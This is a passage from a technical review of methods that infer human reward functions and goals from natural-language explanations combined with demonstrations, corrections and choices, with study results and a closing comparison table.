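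A precise explanation helped more than a vague one. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 after "Be careful", compared with 0.51 without any words. "Be careful" doesn't mention a cone, so its usefulness depends on the prompt also including what the driver did. When Abi Nader and colleagues removed that information, the error rose considerably, because the vague commands were ambiguous without it.

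They also tested a version in which GPT-4o was given the correction and suggested new weights, but the formula did not use the correction directly. This version matched the full system in simulation. In a separate simulated task, where a robot arm had to carry a block around an obstacle, the errors were 0.043 for this version, 0.044 for the full system and 0.102 for the correction alone. If someone describes their preference in terms the robot already uses, a language model can apparently do the inverse reinforcement learning step itself.

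The results were different with less experienced users. When 12 experts taught the robot arm using a 3D mouse and a microphone, both versions with language beat the correction alone by similar amounts. When 15 non-experts taught a simulated car using a steering wheel, the full system had a significantly lower error than the language-model version (p = .015) and the correction alone (p = .040), and participants ranked it above both. They also rated it as more understandable and collaborative than the correction alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

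Abi Nader and colleagues think the difference comes from how non-experts talk. Some gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the robot's features, so the formula relied more on the steering. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the words reduced the effect of the mistaken steering. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted this correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

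These participants all copied a behaviour the experimenters had shown them rather than expressing their own preferences. The study also measured how close the learned weights came to the target, not how the car drove on roads where nobody had corrected it.

### Choices with reasons attached

A person can also give both kinds of evidence by choosing between two options and saying why. Peng and colleagues did this with the FlightPref descriptions, and their rule for unmentioned features has an exact meaning when the reward is linear. Let θJ be the weight on JetBlue and θP the weight on each hundred dollars of price. A traveller who prefers a $400 JetBlue flight to a $300 Delta flight reveals that θJ + θP > 0. If the traveller mentions only the airline, the comparison with swapped prices requires θJ − θP > 0. Both hold only if

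θJ > |θP|

After the swap, JetBlue must have a positive weight, and it must matter more than $100 of price in either direction.

One explanation can create many such comparisons. If there are eight features and the traveller mentions one, there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 ways to swap the values of the others. The method learns quickly because of these extra comparisons, but some of them can be false. Suppose a traveller with weights of 3 for JetBlue and −1 for each $100 of price picks a $200 JetBlue flight over a $600 Delta flight and says only "it's JetBlue". Swapping the prices adds a comparison in which the traveller prefers JetBlue at $600 to Delta at $200, when they would actually prefer Delta, because the JetBlue flight scores −3 and the Delta flight −2.

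The rule is safest when people care about few things. Peng and colleagues tested this with simulated users who judged mushrooms by one, three or all six of their features. Their method beat learning from choices alone in every case, and by the widest margin when few features mattered. FlightPref is a harder case because each of its random weights has a one in five chance of being zero, so a typical customer cares about six or seven of the eight features.

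Explaining a choice takes effort, so the study also compared three groups of 12 people. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and added a description in words. The second group found the task harder than the first group did and took longer. The third group showed no statistically significant increase in difficulty or time over the first, though a modest increase could go undetected in groups this small. The reward models trained on the third group's answers were again the most accurate.

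### Inferring the goal before helping

Other systems use words and behaviour to infer a person's current goal. The one in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* assigns probabilities to possible goals and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose someone puts two bowls on a table and asks a robot to bring the spoons, without specifying how many. The two bowls make a meal for two more likely than a meal for four, say 60% to 40%. If a second trip has a cost of 5 and carrying two unneeded spoons has a cost of 1, bringing two spoons has an expected cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2 and bringing four has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the robot should bring four.

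In experiments, the CLIPS system inferred goals more accurately than the baselines and chose more efficient plans, and its judgements resembled people's. It still needs a way to handle more goals and more ways of helping. Its designers suggest that later versions should plan to gain information, for example by asking the person a question when the answer would change what the robot does.

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) presents FISER, which breaks the same problem into steps. The simplest version predicts the robot's task from the current state, the person's past actions and the instruction. A second version first predicts the subgoal the person wants help with, then predicts the robot's task from the state, the instruction and that subgoal, without using the person's actions again.

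This creates a bottleneck like the one in the two-stage booking agent, except that this system keeps the words and discards the behaviour. The two bowls affect the robot's task only if the predicted subgoal records that the meal is for two. If the subgoal is just "set the table", the evidence about how many spoons to bring is lost before the final step.

FISER originally came in two forms, a Transformer trained from scratch and a set of prompts for GPT-4 Turbo. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) runs the prompts on newer models, including GPT-5, as a baseline. The models still receive the person's actions as well as the instruction. Like CLIPS, FISER infers a goal for the current task, not a lasting reward function.

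### Writing the reward from words alone

A language model can also write the reward function as a program, without using behaviour. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), an early example, translates a high-level instruction into a reward that gives feedback throughout the task, and an optimiser then finds the robot's movements. The reward comes directly from the instruction, without an instruction follower first choosing an action.

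Early language models often wrote code that didn't run. As Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues explain in *GRACE* (2026), the first systems prompted the model again until the code worked. Later ones tried to improve rewards that ran but weren't very good. Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy on each reward and uses the policy's performance to revise the code. This requires a true measure of success. A robot that has to open a drawer can have one, since the drawer either opens or doesn't, but a booking agent doesn't have one, because it is trying to learn the traveller's true reward function. Code as Reward (Venuto and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need the true reward, but it depends on a description of the task or its goal and on a hand-written pipeline.

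A better language model improves all of these systems, but it can fill gaps in an instruction only with general knowledge about people. That knowledge is the same for every traveller, so it can't identify the one who would pay $300 extra for JetBlue.

Behaviour can provide this information, as the steering did for the non-experts whose words didn't match the car's features.

### Recovering rewards and intent from behaviour alone

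Language models can help even when the person says nothing. Sapora and colleagues give a language model expert demonstrations and random behaviour, and ask it to write a Python program that scores the expert's states higher than the random ones. An evolutionary search then improves the program. At each step, it picks some of the better programs and shows the language model the states each one scores badly. The model rewrites the code, and the search keeps the best programs.

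They tested the method in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks such as opening a door of a particular colour. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the programs correctly separated expert states from other states in new trajectories of the same tasks. When one program had to cover many tasks, it also received the goal in words, and a policy trained on its reward succeeded 92% of the time. Training on the true reward gave 95%, and generative adversarial imitation learning gave 31%, even with 2,000 demonstrations per task. To check that the language model hadn't memorised the answers, they added tasks that don't appear in public code. Results on these tasks were mixed. In one that involved opening a matching door, the policy succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% with the true reward.

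The search has limits in more complex settings. The adversarial method with 200 demonstrations beat the programs at controlling a simulated humanoid body, which requires long lists of numbers. Sapora and colleagues also note that neural networks handle images better than programs do.

These tasks have clear goals, which makes the behaviour easy to interpret. Writing the reward as code wouldn't help choose between several explanations for a traveller's booking.

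*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to apply a learned reward to objects it has never covered. Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush in a backpack, and the next scene contains modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. The learned reward has no useful score for any of them. GPT-4o compares the demonstrations with paths that the person didn't prefer and describes the intent in a phrase, such as "pack art supplies". It then decides which new objects serve that intent. The robot treats the clay as a paintbrush and the other objects as irrelevant, and applies its old reward without further training.

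They tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. On the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, their method's win rate was 20% higher than the next best method's, and on the other two it was 7% higher. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without giving it the intent. Matching by appearance wrongly paired a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by description wrongly paired it with a toothbrush. Without the intent, GPT-4o often failed to recognise relevant objects.

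The method depends on inferring the right phrase. If the demonstrations include only a paintbrush, "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" both explain them, but only the first covers modelling clay. Amin, Dennler and Bobu prove that, if the reward varies smoothly, matching a new state to an old one changes the reward by at most an amount proportional to the dissimilarity between them. But the language model judges that dissimilarity using the inferred intent, so the bound doesn't protect against a wrong intent. A sentence from the person would often make the intent clear, but none of the tests included one.

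### Which studies compare against behaviour alone

To find out what the words add, an experiment needs a version of the learner that is trained on the same behaviour without the words. To test transfer, the experiment also has to change something after training.

| Study | Words from the person | Version without the words | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Commands with each demonstration | No | Ranking new trajectories, with new layouts and preferences |
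| Abi Nader and colleagues | Explanations of corrections | Yes | Distance between learned and true weights |
| Peng and colleagues | Reasons for choices | Yes | Probability given to the truly best option |
| Sapora and colleagues | A goal, when one program covers many tasks | Yes, for single tasks | Scoring new trajectories of the same tasks, and success of trained policies |
| Amin, Dennler and Bobu | None | Every version | Ranking trajectories with new objects |

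The studies of corrections and of choices with reasons both find that adding words helps, but they test this only in the situation where the person gave the feedback. Masked IRL has a harder test, with new layouts and new preferences, but every model in it receives the instructions, so its 4.7-fold reduction in demonstrations comes from using the words better, not from having them. Hwang and colleagues couldn't just remove the instruction from a model that covers many preferences, because nothing would then indicate which preference applies. They could instead have trained a separate reward, without words, on the ten demonstrations of each preference and scored it on the same new layouts.
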